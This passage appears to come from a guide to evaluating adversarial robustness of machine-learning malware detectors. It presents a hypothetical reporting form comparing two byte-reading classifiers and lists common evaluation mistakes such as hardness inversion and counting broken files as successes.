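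Engineering time is the hardest part of the attacker's effort to measure and may be the largest. Song and colleagues used an existing attack tool to apply one type of change at a time to 50 malicious programs, then ran the results in an isolated environment. Only 37% still behaved as before, but 96% did after the researchers rewrote most of the operations to handle awkward cases. That rewriting took skilled work, which a byte count doesn't measure. By contrast, the Android attack needed only minutes per app once its creators had built their tool and collected the code to copy.

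A simpler attack may take less effort than any of these. Gilmer and colleagues point out that covering a stop sign with carefully designed stickers takes expertise and may fail in bad light, whereas anyone can knock the sign over. If an equally easy alternative exists, a defence that makes adversarial examples harder to produce may not make the system much safer.

### A reporting form

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, both look for malicious Windows programs. A reads the first 1,536 bytes of each file, and B reads the first 2,000,000. An evaluator tests both with the same attack and fills in the form below. The results are hypothetical. "Changes needed" means the number of changes at which the attack succeeds on half the files.

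| Item | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | a malicious program that A labels "benign" | the same for B |
| Starting files | 500 malicious programs of 3 MB and 500 of 1 MB | the same files |
| Errors before any edit | 6% | 4% |
| Read part | first 1,536 bytes | first 2,000,000 bytes |
| How established | code traced, then checked by replacing blocks | the same |
| Unit | byte | byte |
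| Permitted edits | replacement; appending up to 10,000 bytes in a separate test | the same |
| Changes needed, 3 MB files | 5 | 2,000 |
| Read-part fraction | 0.33% | 0.1% |
| Whole-input fraction | 0.00017% | 0.067% |
| Positions both read and editable, median | 300 | 2,400 |
| Limit on edits in the unread part | none, if the program still works | the same |
| Validity checks | every successful file run in isolation; broken files count as failures | the same |
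| Processing the edit must survive | none tested | none tested |
| Attacker's knowledge | white-box | white-box |
| Randomness | none; 20 repeats gave identical scores | the same |
| Other costs | 1 minute of computing per file; no queries or substitutes | 40 minutes of computing per file; no queries or substitutes |
| Success curve, 3 MB files | 10% at 1 change, 50% at 5, 90% at 13 | 15% at 500 changes, 50% at 2,000, 58% at 5,000 |
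| 1 MB files, replacement only | 50% at 5 changes | 50% at 2,000 changes |
| 1 MB files, appending only | 0% at 10,000 bytes | 85% at 10,000 bytes |

The form includes what Carlini and colleagues ask for in their evaluation guide, notably a description of the attacker and a curve instead of a single success rate. It also includes the four items from Pierazzi and colleagues, although plausibility needs its own row if a person will inspect the files. The rows for starting files and for errors on unedited files follow the advice of Gilmer and colleagues.

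If a classifier reads random positions, the table would have to replace "20 repeats gave identical scores" with the number of runs per file and the chance of success in one attempt and in as many attempts as the service allows. For a sampled video or a shrunken image, the unit and the size groups change, but the other rows stay the same.

#### Which of the two is harder to fool

B looks much better than A by change count, because the attacker has to change 2,000 bytes instead of five. But A looks better by read-part fraction, because the attacker has to change 0.33% of what A reads and only 0.1% of what B reads. Both calculations are correct but useful for different decisions.

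A buyer who needs a detector to withstand deliberate attacks should first compare the change count with the number of usable positions. To fool A, an attacker needs to change five of about 300 positions. To fool B, the attacker needs 2,000 of about 2,400, and many files have fewer than that, which is why B's success curve hardly rises after 2,000 changes. B's advantage holds for 3 MB files but mostly disappears for 1 MB files if the attacker may append data, because B can read another million bytes. If most incoming programs are small, the buyer should give more weight to the 85% than to the 2,000.

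The read-part fraction is the right comparison if the amount of tampering grows with the amount read. Suppose a tool for disguising programs alters one byte in every 500 throughout a file. A then reads about three altered bytes, fewer than the five the attack needed, while B reads 4,000, twice what the attack needed. Neither result is certain, because the tool doesn't choose its bytes as carefully as the attack did. But B is exposed to many more changes, which the bare count doesn't show.

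A's higher fraction is weak evidence that A has the better network, because bytes that B reads but has learned to ignore would also lower B's fraction. Each classifier's own fraction is more useful to a developer deciding what to repair. Both fractions are far below 100%, which suggests that the networks need repair, rather than the choice of positions.

Neither comparison accounts for the bytes a classifier doesn't read. In a 3 MB file, A leaves 99.95% of the bytes unread and B leaves a third unread. This difference may matter more than everything else on the form to a buyer who worries about malicious code late in a file, though B would also miss some of that code.

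### Common mistakes and their signs

Some mistakes are visible in the results. Gilmer and colleagues use the term *hardness inversion* for results in which a classifier seems more robust against a stronger attacker. A stronger attacker can always copy what a weaker one did, so a lower success rate means that the evaluator's attack missed changes that would have worked. The first column of the MalConv table has a small example, where success falls from 2% with 5,000 appended bytes to 1% with 10,000. The difference is only about four files out of 400, but it fits the researchers' explanation that the single-step attack was failing on that model. A white-box attack that does worse than a transfer attack is a sign of the same problem.

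Other evaluators leave out the errors that a classifier makes without any attack. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked only malware that the classifier had detected, which is a sensible way to measure the effect of an edit. Their test set had 5,952 malicious apps. The ordinary classifier missed 622 of these before any edit (10%), and a version that other researchers had designed to resist attacks missed 1,844 (31%). An attacker who changed nothing would have succeeded about three times as often against the hardened version. Readers can spot this omission when a paper reports a success rate without the error rate on unedited files. If a detector misses 10% of unedited malware and an attack works on half of the rest, the attacker gets 55% of files through.

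Files can also disappear from the results because the attack tool failed on them. Pierazzi and colleagues report a success rate of 100% but exclude apps on which their software crashed, blaming the software library rather than the method. Excluding them is reasonable when testing whether the classifier can resist the attack, but the crashes should count as failures when estimating how many apps a real attacker could disguise with the same tool. Readers can detect such exclusions by checking whether the number of files at the start matches the number used to calculate the final percentage.

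Several more mistakes leave recognisable signs:

- The evaluator counted broken files as successes. The report describes no test of the edited files, or tests only a few of them. If 60% of files evade detection but only 37% of edited files still work, the rate for working malware may be nearer 22%.
- The test files all fit within the classifier's limit. The largest file in the test set is just below that limit, or the report gives no file sizes.
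- The denominator includes padding. A fixed number of appended bytes has the same percentage for a small file and a large one.
- The attack used only part of the room available. The success curve is still rising at the largest edit tested, or it levels off while many usable positions remain unchanged.
- The model was not good enough to be worth attacking. Its accuracy on new files is low, or a change that should be harmless, such as appending random bytes, often alters its output.
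- The evaluator treated a changed label as a successful attack on the whole system. The report has no result for the components that act later. When Song and colleagues ran 30 altered ransomware programs that had evaded the antivirus products' file scanners, two of the three products still blocked them. The third let them encrypt the test machine's files when it was offline but detected all 30 when it was online.
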